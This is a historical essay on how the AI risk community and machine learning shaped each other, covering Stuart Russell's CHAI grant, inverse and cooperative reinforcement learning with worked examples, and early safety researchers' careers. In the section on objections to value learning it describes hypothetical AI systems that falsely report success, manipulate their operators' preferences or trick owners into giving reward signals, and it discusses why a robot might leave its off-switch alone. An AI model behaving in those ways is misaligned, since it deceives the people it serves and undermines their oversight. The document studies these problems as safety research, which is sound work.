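By 2016 the AI risk community was supporting Russell financially. On 29 August the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to the University of California, Berkeley, to launch the centre under his leadership. Open Philanthropy (2016), which made the grant, reports the same sum. Open Philanthropy had discussed funding his work with him several times before, and the plan for a centre took shape after it made AI risk a major priority for 2016.

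Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for its grant. The first was that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish AI safety as part of machine learning and AI and make it easier for researchers to enter the subject. The second was Russell himself, who had a good reputation throughout the field and appeared to be more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than "any comparably senior, mainstream academic of whom we are aware". The funder was paying for standing that the AI risk community lacked. Since it knew of nobody else quite like him by 2016, there is a limit to how far his case can be generalised.

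Open Philanthropy's money was decisive. Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. His other funding was roughly $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Most of it was already committed or soon would be. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million, but no decision was due until 2017. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new funding and knew of no one else likely to provide it soon.

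Russell and his colleagues set the research programme. The topics included inferring human values from behaviour, text and video, handling goals that involve ill-defined terms such as "health", and the structure of human values given that people are inconsistent. The planned collaborators were professors at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, most of them computer scientists, and none came from MIRI. They included Selman, whom Russell had recommended to GiveWell in 2014. In the same conversation, Russell had said that the subject needed a technical framework built by established researchers before large funders would pay for it. Two and a half years later, a funder that had come out of effective altruism paid established researchers to build one. Here Russell influenced how the community spent its money, whatever influence it had had on him before 2013.

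Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that, after two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records that the grant was renewed in January 2021 for another five years, at $11,955,246, more than twice the original sum.

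## Did the idea of learning human values come from machine learning or from the AI risk community?

In 2016, the research programme of Russell's new centre included inferring human values from behaviour. He had posed the underlying problem in 1998, and two years later he and a co-author published methods for solving it. The AI risk community had made its own proposals for machines that adopt human values, the earliest around 2004. If Russell took the idea from the community, that would show far more influence than a citation in his textbook does. If the community took it from machine learning, it was reading the field that critics say it ignored.

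The technique came from machine learning. The AI risk community wrote about using something like it to keep a very powerful machine safe before Russell did, although neither was the first to have the idea.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning goes from a reward to behaviour, while inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour of a person or animal and looks for the reward that would explain it. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page paper for a conference on computational learning theory. Andrew Ng, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) with him.

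Ng and Russell had two uses in mind, neither related to dangerous machines. A machine could acquire a skill by working out what an expert is trying to achieve, and a scientist could work out what a natural system is optimising. Ng and Russell discussed foraging bees and singing birds (McGill University, 2024, course slides).

The mathematics begins with a fixed set of states that the world can be in. For each action *a*, a table *P*ₐ gives the chances that the action leads from each state to every other. *R* lists the reward for each state. A number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less than earlier ones. The observer knows all of this except *R*, and also sees the action the person takes in each state, written *a*₁.

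Now let *V* list the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the person can expect from each state by carrying on as before. Each entry is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the observed action leads:

*V* = *R* + γ*P*₁*V*

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of slides for a course at Seoul National University, derives the condition from this point. The reward for the present state is the same whatever the person does next, so only the next state matters. The behaviour is therefore optimal exactly when, in every state, the observed action leads on average to somewhere at least as valuable as any alternative would:

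*P*₁*V* ≥ *P*ₐ*V* for every other action *a*

Solving the first equation for *V* and substituting the result gives a condition on the rewards alone, in which *I* is the identity matrix:

(*P*₁ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

If every reward is zero, the left-hand side is zero, so the condition holds for any behaviour. The same is true of any reward that is equal in every state, because no choice is then better or worse than another.

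Many different rewards can satisfy the condition, as a small example shows. An owner makes one hot drink every morning and always makes coffee, though tea is just as easy. The two states are having coffee and having tea. Since the owner will make coffee tomorrow in either case, the states differ only in today's reward, and the condition requires only that the reward for coffee be at least the reward for tea. Rewards of 1 for coffee and 0 for tea satisfy it, as do 100 and 99, or 0 and 0.

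Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that Russell saw this ambiguity in 1998. He and Ng dealt with it in 2000 by choosing, among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour, the one that makes that behaviour look best compared with the alternatives. They could find it by linear programming, a standard optimisation method. If rewards may run from −1 to 1, the rule gives coffee 1 and tea −1. This is a sensible way to pick one answer, but the owner may like coffee only slightly better than tea.

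This was acceptable in robotics. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a machine can come close to an expert's performance even if it never recovers the expert's true reward. Ge (2016), in a presentation of the paper under the same title, lists four-legged robots, simulated motorway driving and autonomous helicopters among the results. A helicopter that flies like its pilot is a success whatever the pilot wanted. But a machine with much wider powers would have to act in situations where no one had shown it what to do, and there the difference between two rewards that both explain the expert's past behaviour could matter a great deal.

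### Three cups of coffee

People do not always choose what they like best, so later researchers dropped the assumption of perfect behaviour. In one common model, the chance that someone picks an option is proportional to the exponential of its value, so people are more likely to choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones.

Suppose a robot sees its owner choose coffee over tea three times. It starts with two equally likely hypotheses: coffee has a reward of 1 and tea 0, or the reverse. The owner picks each drink with probability proportional to exp(2 × reward). The chance of choosing coffee each time is e² ÷ (e² + 1), or about 0.88, on the coffee hypothesis and about 0.12 on the tea hypothesis. Cubing these gives the chance of three coffees in a row, and dividing each result by their sum gives the robot's new probabilities. The probability of the coffee hypothesis rises from 0.5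 to about 0.998.

Now add a third hypothesis, equally likely at the start, that the owner is indifferent and chooses at random.

| Hypothesis | Chance of one coffee | Chance of three | Probability with two hypotheses | Probability with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee worth 1 | 0.881 | 0.683 | 0.998 | 0.844 |
| Tea worth 1 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Indifferent | 0.500 | 0.125 | not considered | 0.154 |

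The owner did the same thing in both calculations. The robot's confidence fell from 0.998 to 0.84 only because its designer allowed for one more explanation. More evidence would help here, since ten coffees in a row would bring its confidence in the coffee hypothesis back above 0.99. But evidence can only distinguish between explanations that predict different behaviour.

### Russell's proposal

Russell turned this robotics method into a proposal for safe AI in a second short essay for Edge, from about the same time as "Of Myths and Moonshine". He argued that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions", because the system's utility function may be wrong. AI researchers, like economists and statisticians, had treated that function as supplied from outside, so they did not blame the system for bad results. Russell asked why not, since people would blame him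 if he behaved that way.

Russell proposed that the machine learn the function, and he suggested a form of inverse reinforcement learning. For example, a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee learns something about how desirable coffee is in some circumstances. He added that the robot should not come to want coffee for itself, but should learn its part in a joint problem whose aim is to satisfy human values.

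He did not think this would be easy, because people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, and they disagree. Nobody knew whether small errors in the learned values would do more damage as machines became more capable. His reasons for optimism included the huge amount of writing and film that shows what people do and what others think of it, and the commercial need for household robots that behave well. He also suggested that a machine with very broad initial assumptions about human values, and an aversion to risk, would consult people at length before doing anything serious.

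In a Quanta Magazine interview in the spring of 2015, Russell described the method as "one answer" to the question he was working on. He conceded that the phrase "provably aligned with human values" was deliberately provocative, because it joined a mathematical word to something that may always stay partly mysterious. He hoped to prove only that a machine had learned the basics well enough not to be very harmful, even if it missed some details. His example of a machine that had not learned the basics was a household robot that cooks the cat because the fridge is empty and the children are hungry.

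In the Edge essay, Russell again credited Omohundro and Bostrom for the account of the danger, but he drew the solution from his own field. He noted that economists had a related technique that uses people's decisions over time to estimate what they are trying to maximise.

### Making it a game for two

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalized the proposal. Its four authors, including Russell, were all at Berkeley. They saw two problems with having a robot watch a person, infer the person's reward and adopt it. One is that a robot that watched someone make coffee would want coffee for itself, which is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of increasing the human's reward. The harder problem is that the plan assumes the person behaves as if nobody were watching. Making coffee quickly is a poor way to teach someone to make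 it. A good teacher explains the steps, shows where the spare coffee is and lets the learner try.

They therefore described a game in which two players, a human and a robot, receive the same reward. A quantity θ determines the human's reward function. The human knows θ, but the robot knows only how likely each possible value is. At each step, both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. Because the robot is rewarded according to a function it does not know, it gains by learning and the human gains by teaching, so the designers do not have to add either motive.

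In their worked example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples together. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make only two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. A human acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But from two staples the robot can conclude only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the human loses 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and the mixed choice is worth 51 in total, so the human should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92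 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An expert acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot can act optimally knowing only the state of the world and its current beliefs about θ, without any other record of the past. The game is still hard to solve, but far easier than most problems in which two players hold different information. They then tested teaching on a simulated grid, where the human steers for the first half of the game and the robot takes over from a random position. The ordinary expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teaching version visited every good area, so the robot learned more accurately what was valuable. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, teaching did better on all three measures. An algorithm played the human throughout, so the experiment shows what an ideal teacher would achieve,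 without testing whether people can teach this way. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, notes that for complicated robots, people may find it easier to do the task well than to teach it optimally.

For AI risk, the main change is that designers no longer give the robot a goal that it treats as certain. Russell, in *AI*, a slide presentation on MIRI's website, uses this to explain why such a robot would let people switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying out the plan at once is worth 2 on average. If the owner knows which case is true and can stop the robot, the bad case is worth 0 instead of −10, and the average rises to 6. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. The argument assumes that the owner knows what is good for them, and it weakens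 as the robot grows certain.

### What the community had written

The AI risk community instead came to the subject by imagining a superintelligent machine and asking what goal it could safely have. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that the first self-improving AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He left open how a machine would find this out.

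Daniel Dewey, one of FHI's first technical recruits, came closer to describing a mechanism in "Learning What to Value" (2011). LessWrong's *value learning* page credits him with suggesting value learning. Dewey argued against training a powerful machine on rewards alone, because it would pursue the rewards themselves, which can differ from what its makers value. In his alternative, the machine considers many possible utility functions and weights each by its probability given the evidence. It judges an action by scoring each future the action might lead to, using the weighted average of the utility functions, and then averaging those scores over the futures.

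*Superintelligence 21*, a February 2015 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, illustrates the difference with an owner who calls some of a machine's actions "friendly". A machine trained on rewards might try to hear the word as often as possible. Dewey's machine treats the word as evidence about a goal it pursues but cannot observe directly, so it gains nothing by tricking the owner into saying "friendly", which would only make the evidence less reliable.

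This is very close to Russell's later position that a machine should be uncertain about what people want, and Dewey published it five years before the cooperative game. But Dewey did not invent the uncertainty either. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, Ramachandran and Amir had put probabilities on candidate reward functions in 2007, within ordinary work on inverse reinforcement learning. Dewey added the argument that a very capable machine ought to be built this way for safety. He did not specify how evidence about people should change the probabilities, and one member of the reading group could not see how anyone would implement them. Machine learning researchers had worked out how to do this, at least for simple cases like the three cups of coffee.

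MIRI knew some of that literature. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) recommended preference learning, a branch of AI, and cited a 2004 method by Nielsen and Jensen that treats inconsistent choices as random departures from a true utility function. Muehlhauser and Helm wanted to explain the inconsistencies with neuroscience instead. They described the brain as having one system that assigns value by deliberate planning and a cruder one that repeats whatever worked before. They suggested that a researcher might recover a person's real values by discounting the choices the cruder system made.

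Their paper also contains a precedent older than anything by Dewey, Yudkowsky or Russell. In 1982 I. J. Good imagined a machine that would study many examples of behaviour people called ethical, along with discussions of ethics, and form general theories from them. Muehlhauser and Helm thought such learning from cases was unsafe, and concluded that "goal system designs must be explicit to be safe". They told a well-known story about a neural network that seemed to recognise tanks hidden in a forest but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

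By January 2015 MIRI had moved some way from that conclusion. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, repeated the tank story but drew a different lesson, that a safe system must notice where its examples leave something undecided and ask. He thought writing down human values by hand was difficult if not impossible, as it is for a description of a cat. He quoted Russell's two-month-old argument about variables that an objective leaves out, and cited Russell's 2000 paper with Ng as one way to build a system that does what its operators mean. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced the paper on 29 January as the last of six on the institute's research agenda. That week *Superintelligence 20*, another post for the reading group, mentioned that inverse reinforcement learning could be useful for giving machines human goals, "as has been observed before".

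So the community was reading Russell on this point, and had noticed his method by the time he publicly recommended it. But it had written little about value learning. The February post called Dewey's four-year-old paper the main work on the subject in AI safety.

### Objections to learning values from behaviour

The AI risk community's distinctive contribution was criticism. Soares imagined an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. A system could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend, report success and spend the money it saved on improving the operator's life. An operator who trusts the report will be happier in the second case, so a system that learns only from what the operator sees would learn the wrong thing. The cooperative game does not solve this problem, because both players see the true state of the world and so neither can be deceived about it.

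Soares had two further worries. The first was that a machine that raises its score by satisfying its operator's preferences might try to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. Forbidding it to affect the operator would not work, because even asking a question affects the operator. Armstrong (2015), working at FHI, addressed the related problem of a machine with a motive to influence which values it learns. His paper, *Motivated Value Selection*, described an "indifferent" design without that motive. Soares's second worry was that the machine's model of the world may change. If its makers define diamond in terms of carbon atoms and it later adopts a physics of protons, neutrons and electrons, it may no longer find anything that its goal refers to. The same problem could arise when its model of the operator changes.

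Others challenged the assumption that behaviour reveals values at all. *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers*, a post on LessWrong, considers a machine that looks for the simplest utility function that explains what people do. It would learn their biases and limited intelligence along with their values, and then pursue all of them. The post suggests building the known biases into the model of how people choose, but the machine would still learn any bias left out as a value.

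Christiano sharpened this in an essay on what he called the easy goal inference problem. He assumed unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation, and argued that even then nobody would know how to work out what the person wants. A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes too. To do better than people, a machine needs a theory of which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and the theories in use amounted to treating behaviour as sensible choices plus random noise. Christiano still called inferring goals from behaviour a particularly promising angle on AI safety, because researchers could start building and testing such systems right away, and he thought it worked well enough in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another.

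The coffee example shows why more observation does not solve this. Suppose the owner prefers tea but usually picks the wrong drink, choosing with probability proportional to exp(−2 × reward). The chance of coffee each morning is then 0.881, the same as for a coffee lover who usually chooses well, so the robot cannot tell the two apart however many mornings it observes. It settles on coffee only because its designer assumed that people tend to choose what they like. That assumption is reasonable for drinks, but less so for gambling or saving for retirement. Mindermann and Armstrong's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* generalised the point in 2018. It showed that an agent's preferences cannot be inferred from its behaviour without knowing how rational the agent is, even by favouring the simplest explanation. Armstrong was still at FHI, and the paper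 appeared at one of the main machine learning conferences, so by then the community's objection had become a result in the field it was criticising.

### Who was the pioneer?

Quanta Magazine's headline called Russell an "Artificial Intelligence Pioneer". The word fits his work on inverse reinforcement learning, since he posed the problem under that name and co-wrote one of the first papers to solve it, although economists had already been estimating people's objectives from their decisions. It fits less well for the wider idea of making AI safe by having it learn human values, which Good had sketched in 1982 and Dewey had developed into a version for superintelligent machines in 2011. In 2015 and 2016, Russell connected the safety problem to a working branch of machine learning, with definitions, theorems and experiments that other researchers could build on, which nobody at MIRI or FHI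 had done.

There is little evidence that the community gave Russell the solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite only one work from the community, Bostrom's book, and they cite it for the importance of the problem. They don't cite Dewey, Soares or Yudkowsky. FLI was among their funders, so the community helped pay for the work. Dewey's ideas may also have reached Russell in conversation, because the two wrote a research agenda together, but Russell hardly needed them for the mathematics.

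The method did not lead people to worry about AI either. Ng had worked out its equations with Russell, yet he became one of the best-known sceptics of AI risk. In 2015, as chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, he compared fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied in his slides, without naming anyone, that the right comparison is spending billions on moving humanity to Mars with no plan for what to breathe. The two men knew the technique equally well but drew opposite conclusions about the danger. Russell had known it for fifteen years before he became convinced of the danger in 2013. He became worried for other reasons, and then found that he already had a tool for addressing the problem.

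### The method in 2025 and 2026

Inverse reinforcement learning is now standard teaching material, and Oh's course in Seoul still derived Ng and Russell's condition in 2026. Researchers have also narrowed the ambiguity that Russell saw at the start. Cao and colleagues showed that, for agents who choose with a certain kind of randomness, an observer can identify the reward by watching the same agent in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount rates. Their result does not help when nobody knows how the agent makes mistakes.

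Chatbot companies do something related when they train a model on people's choices between two answers, but the model then learns from judgments of its output rather than from observations of how people live.

There is still a gap between applying the method to a helicopter and using it to teach a superintelligent machine human values in general. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025), a philosopher at the University of Michigan, observes that researchers on value learning still mostly infer values from behaviour, while people care about far more than they can show by acting. Someone may care whether a distant species survives and never have the chance to do anything about it. De Font-Reaulx argues that a person's values are rationally connected, so a machine could infer the unseen ones from those it has already learned, using models of how people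 attribute beliefs and desires to one another.

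## Were the young researchers recruits from machine learning or members who went into it?

Russell had taught at Berkeley for fourteen years before MIRI existed, so he clearly didn't enter the field because of the AI risk community. The younger researchers are harder to place. Steinhardt, Christiano, Amodei and Viktoriya Krakovna, a statistics student at Harvard who helped found FLI, were students or postdocs when they took up AI risk, and some of them may have chosen machine learning because of it. What each of them shows about the community's engagement with the field depends on whether they came to the community or to machine learning first.

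### Jacob Steinhardt

Steinhardt described his route into machine learning in a 2021 episode of Imbue's podcast, *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*. He started university planning to become a mathematics professor working on graph theory. He enjoyed a summer research programme after his first year, but it left him wondering what the work was for, partly because the other students were more socially conscious than he was. He then tried economics, biology, cognitive science and robotics, and came to think that the last two lacked foundations that machine learning could supply.

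His other reason for choosing a doctorate in machine learning was the future of AI. By 2011 he thought AI would have a huge effect on the world within 50 or 100 years, because anything smarter than people was bound to. He had read arguments that it could be very risky, and others that it would be among the best technologies ever invented. He was not sure which to believe, but thought the question was important enough to investigate thoroughly.

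This recollection dates from ten years later and doesn't include an author or forum, but older evidence supports it. In December 2010 a commenter named jsteinhardt joined a LessWrong discussion about what one could safely do with a hostile AI. The publication list on Steinhardt's Stanford page has a robotics paper from 2011, and its earliest machine learning item is a workshop abstract from the end of that year. So he was reading and arguing about dangerous AI on Yudkowsky's forum about a year before he published anything in machine learning.

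Steinhardt began his doctorate at Stanford in 2012, and the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* lists him as a new fellow that year. He also co-founded the Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) in 2012 with Christiano, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang. Kumar (2016) describes the program in *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt*. Each summer the founders invited 30 to 35 mathematically gifted high school students for two weeks of classes on subjects such as biases in reasoning, effective altruism and, in later years, machine learning and existential risk. Zhang said they did not push students to become effective altruists or to go into AI. In his application to FLI for $88,050, Steinhardt stated more openly that the purpose was to make the next generation of AI researchers thoughtful and safety-conscious.

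#### His break with the forum's view of statistics

Yudkowsky's essays treat Bayesian reasoning as the standard for good thinking. A Bayesian keeps revising the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in. Frequentists look for procedures whose performance is guaranteed whatever the truth turns out to be. In February 2014 Steinhardt took the frequentists' side on LessWrong, in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*.

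One of his examples is a gambler who sees how other people have bet on a horse race before betting himself. He can follow a rule that gives more weight to the people who have lost least so far. Suppose he can lose between 0 and 1 on each race. The standard result is that after *T* races, his average loss per race is at most √(ln *N* ÷ 2*T*) more than that of the best of the *N* people he watches. With a billion people to watch, this is about 0.10 after 1,000 races and 0.03 after 10,000. The bound holds however the races come out, even if somebody arranges the results to hurt him.

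Steinhardt wrote that two years earlier he had been sure Bayesian methods were superior, and that he had found it "life-altering" to watch this certainty dissolve. He could have picked up the conviction from Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist who models thought as Bayesian inference and whose class he had taken, or from Zoubin Ghahramani, a leading Bayesian with whom he had written his first machine learning papers. The essay is therefore not clear evidence of a member of LessWrong unlearning its doctrine at graduate school. Yudkowsky replied that Bayesianism was meant as a background theory, and that whenever a frequentist method works there should be a Bayesian explanation of why.

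Steinhardt also criticised effective altruism. In *Another critique of effective altruism*, published on 5 January 2014, Steinhardt (2014) complained that the movement relied too much on "tried and true" options, such as taking a well-paid job to donate, and made over-confident claims without enough research. Eight days later, MIRI called him a member of the movement in its summary of the October 2013 meeting. He opens the critique by welcoming "such self-examination", as either a member or a sympathetic outsider could. MIRI's label is reasonable, because by then he had co-founded a summer school that taught effective altruism.

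#### How AI risk entered his research

His first topic at Stanford, which was unrelated to AI risk, was how a program should reason when it has too little computing time, for example when it must search an enormous number of possible translations of a sentence. Deep learning mostly removed the problem, and he later called the topic very poorly chosen in terms of timing. Meanwhile he looked for a way to work on the risks. He first tried to formally specify what a piece of software should do, but gave up because it was too hard.

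He then asked why it should be difficult to get a learning system to do what people want by giving it examples, since human wishes are complicated but so is the world, and machines learn about the world from data. Steinhardt answered that learning what people want differs from learning about the world once a machine meets a new situation. The machine keeps receiving observations of the world, so it can correct its predictions, but it may get no new information about what people would want, especially if it acts too quickly for them to respond or is smarter than they are.

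This led him to robustness, the study of learning systems that keep working when the data change or someone tampers with them. One of his results concerns a dataset in which two thirds of the entries may be fake. If the fakes form two sets that look as coherent as the real data, no method can pick out the real third. A program can still learn three models, one from each set, and one of them is guaranteed to be right. Even he was unsure of the result's practical value, but it was publishable mathematics on a question he had reached by thinking about AI risk.

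In June 2015 Steinhardt addressed his own profession in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. The essay begins by noting that Russell and other AI researchers, Elon Musk, Bill Gates, MIRI and FHI had recently been discussing the risks. Steinhardt then explains that he is a doctoral student in machine learning and hopes other researchers will set out their views too. He separates the problems that ordinary engineering would catch from those that would take an extraordinary effort. When he posted the essay on LessWrong, he said he had written it for other academics.

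After finishing his doctorate he spent four months at Open Philanthropy and six at OpenAI, then joined the statistics faculty at Berkeley. He is also chief executive of Transluce, a laboratory he co-founded that builds tools for inspecting AI systems. He introduced Transluce to LessWrong in October 2024, and the posts listed there under jsteinhardt continue into March 2025, more than fourteen years after his comments on the hostile AI.

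### Paul Christiano

The discussion Steinhardt joined in December 2010 was about Christiano's post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). Christiano, then an undergraduate at MIT, published it on the community's own forum on 20 December under the name paulfchristiano. It drew 129 comments, including an objection from Yudkowsky. No other researcher in this group wrote about AI risk so early.

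In November 2012 Christiano attended MIRI's first research workshop. According to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), the resulting paper had four authors: Christiano (listed at Berkeley), Yudkowsky, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. According to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth*, Christiano devised the central idea, and he and others developed it at several more workshops. He presented it at Harvard on 15 October 2013.

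The paper offers a way around a theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s. A formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it would then contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is false". Christiano and his co-authors replaced truth with probability. Their system gives every sentence φ a probability P(φ), and it can also talk about those probabilities. They required that

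if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1

for all fractions *a* and *b*. In words, whenever a probability really lies between two bounds, the system is certain that it does.

Let G be a sentence equivalent to "the probability of G is below one half". If P(G) were below one half, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above one half, the system would assign probability 1 to G being false, so P(G) would be 0. Both cases are contradictions, so P(G) must be exactly one half. The system avoids the paradox because it assigns probability 1 to P(G) being within any positive margin of one half, however small, but not to P(G) being exactly one half.

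Christiano's first research on AI risk was therefore in mathematical logic and involved no data or training. His doctorate was in learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can learn and from how much data. Filan (2021), introducing him on an AI safety podcast, says he finished it in 2017. He was at Berkeley by March 2013, more than two years after his LessWrong post. From about 2014 he was writing about machines that learn, including a proposal late that year for "approval-directed" agents, which take whichever action their overseer would rate highest.

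In AI Magazine's printing of the open letter by Russell and colleagues, his name comes after those of Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and three other MIRI researchers, and before those of four FHI researchers. The editor explains that the early signatories appear in the order and form in which they signed, so his place in the list doesn't settle which group he belonged to. It suggests only that he heard of the letter through the same people at about the same time, which is unsurprising, since he had been going to MIRI's workshops for two years. He described himself only as a graduate student in computer science at Berkeley.

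Christiano later joined OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team that worked on aligning language models, and then founded the Alignment Research Center. He was also a research associate at FHI. In 2024 the US government made him head of safety at its new AI Safety Institute.

He is the clearest case of prior membership in the narrow sense. He belonged to the community before he became a machine learning researcher, so a defender who cites him as a researcher it won over is mistaken.

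### Dario Amodei

Amodei's early ties are harder to establish. He did his doctorate at Princeton on the electrical activity of networks of neurons, then moved to Stanford. The earliest dated evidence connecting him with AI risk is from the October 2013 meeting, where MIRI counted him among the effective altruists.

The label also covered Karnofsky, who was certainly attached to the movement, and MIRI may have applied it loosely to three people who arrived together. But MIRI published its summary of the disagreements only after every participant was happy with the shared draft, so Amodei had a chance to read how it presented him, if the introduction was in the draft. Even if the label was right, it does not by itself place him in the part of the movement that worried about machines. The meeting is better evidence, because a biophysicist who spends hours arguing about MIRI's plans has evidently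 thought about AI risk before.

He had not yet worked in machine learning, however. In late 2014 he joined the speech recognition group at Baidu under Andrew Ng, Russell's former co-author and a sceptic about AI risk. He then moved to Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. He was at OpenAI by August 2016, the date of the Future of Life Institute podcast *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*. He co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and is its chief executive.

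Defenders of the community often cite the October meeting as a case of MIRI listening to machine learning researchers. That describes Amodei only in hindsight, since he was then a scientist in another field and entered deep learning a year later. Steinhardt was a better example, although he was then starting the second year of his doctorate.

Whether Amodei was a member before he went into machine learning depends on how broadly one defines the community. No dated evidence places him on LessWrong or at a MIRI workshop before October 2013. In the broad sense he probably qualifies, given what MIRI said and the evidence of his interest. He is also the only one of the four who began his machine learning career at a company rather than a university, and its chief scientist thought worrying about AI risk was premature, so it is unlikely that anyone in the community steered him there.

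### Viktoriya Krakovna

Krakovna signed the January 2015 letter as a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard and a co-founder of FLI. Because she helped found one of the community's organisations in 2014, she was by definition a member in the broad sense. Her ties to LessWrong are harder to date. In May 2015 Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, recommended to FLI's readers a survey of expert opinion by Scott Alexander, a blogger who had made his name on LessWrong. She was encouraged by his finding that the sceptics and the believers among leading AI researchers gave nearly the same advice, to avoid panic and put a few bright people to work on the problem.

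Her statistical work moved towards neural networks late in her doctorate. In 2016 she published a paper with the Harvard computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez on making one type of neural network easier to interpret. After completing the degree that year, she joined DeepMind to work on AI safety.

She had therefore co-founded an AI risk organisation two years before her first work on neural networks. A strict critic could say that she was in a neighbouring field all along, because much of machine learning is statistics under another name. Still, she took the risks seriously before she became an expert in deep learning.

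### Five shorter records

Owain Evans signed the same letter as a doctoral student at MIT in probabilistic computing, which builds programs that reason with uncertain quantities. He also commented on a draft of the research priorities that went with it. By January 2015 he was both a researcher in a branch of AI and a friend of the community, and the letter does not show which came first. He later worked at FHI.

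Jan Leike wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning at the Australian National University. In 2016 he published a paper with two MIRI researchers, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein, on how agents can reason about one another. He had therefore begun working with MIRI as a student, but one already trained in a subject close to machine learning. He spent some time at FHI before going to DeepMind, then moved to OpenAI, and joined Anthropic in 2024. He may be the closest in this group to a technically trained researcher whom the community drew in, though a joint paper doesn't prove that the community's arguments drew him.

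Taylor moved in the opposite direction, from MIRI towards machine learning. At an effective altruism conference in 2016 she presented a new MIRI project, which she later wrote up as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017). The project was based on the premise that future general AI might have much in common with the machine learning systems of the time.

Chris Olah, who never took a doctorate, was a researcher at Google Brain by 2016. His first dated work on AI risk is the paper he wrote with Amodei that year, so the dates suggest that colleagues may have persuaded him after he had entered deep learning. He later worked at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic.

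David Krueger trained at MILA, a large deep learning institute in Montreal. In June 2020 he and Critch published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), on how technical research could take more account of humanity's long-term survival. Critch had helped to found SPARC and was by then at Russell's Berkeley centre. The collaboration came too late to show how Krueger first encountered AI risk.

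### The order of events

| Researcher | First dated contact with the community | Doctorate | First machine learning work | First dated work on AI risk | Later posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | December 2010, LessWrong comments | AI, Stanford, from 2012 | Late 2011, workshop abstract | 2013 meeting; June 2015 essay | Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, Berkeley, Transluce |
| Christiano | December 2010, LessWrong post | Learning theory, Berkeley, by March 2013 to 2017 | Doctoral research | December 2010 post; November 2012 workshop | OpenAI, Alignment Research Center, US AI Safety Institute |
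| Amodei | October 2013, meeting with MIRI | Biophysics, Princeton, before 2013 | Late 2014, speech recognition at Baidu | 2013 meeting; June 2016 paper | Google Brain, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Krakovna | 2014, co-founded FLI | Statistics, Harvard, to 2016 | 2016, interpreting neural networks | 2014, FLI | DeepMind |
| Evans | By January 2015, FLI letter | Probabilistic computing, MIT | Doctoral research | By January 2015, comments on FLI's priorities | FHI |
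| Leike | By 2016, paper with MIRI staff | Reinforcement learning, Australian National University | Doctoral research | By 2016 | FHI, DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic |
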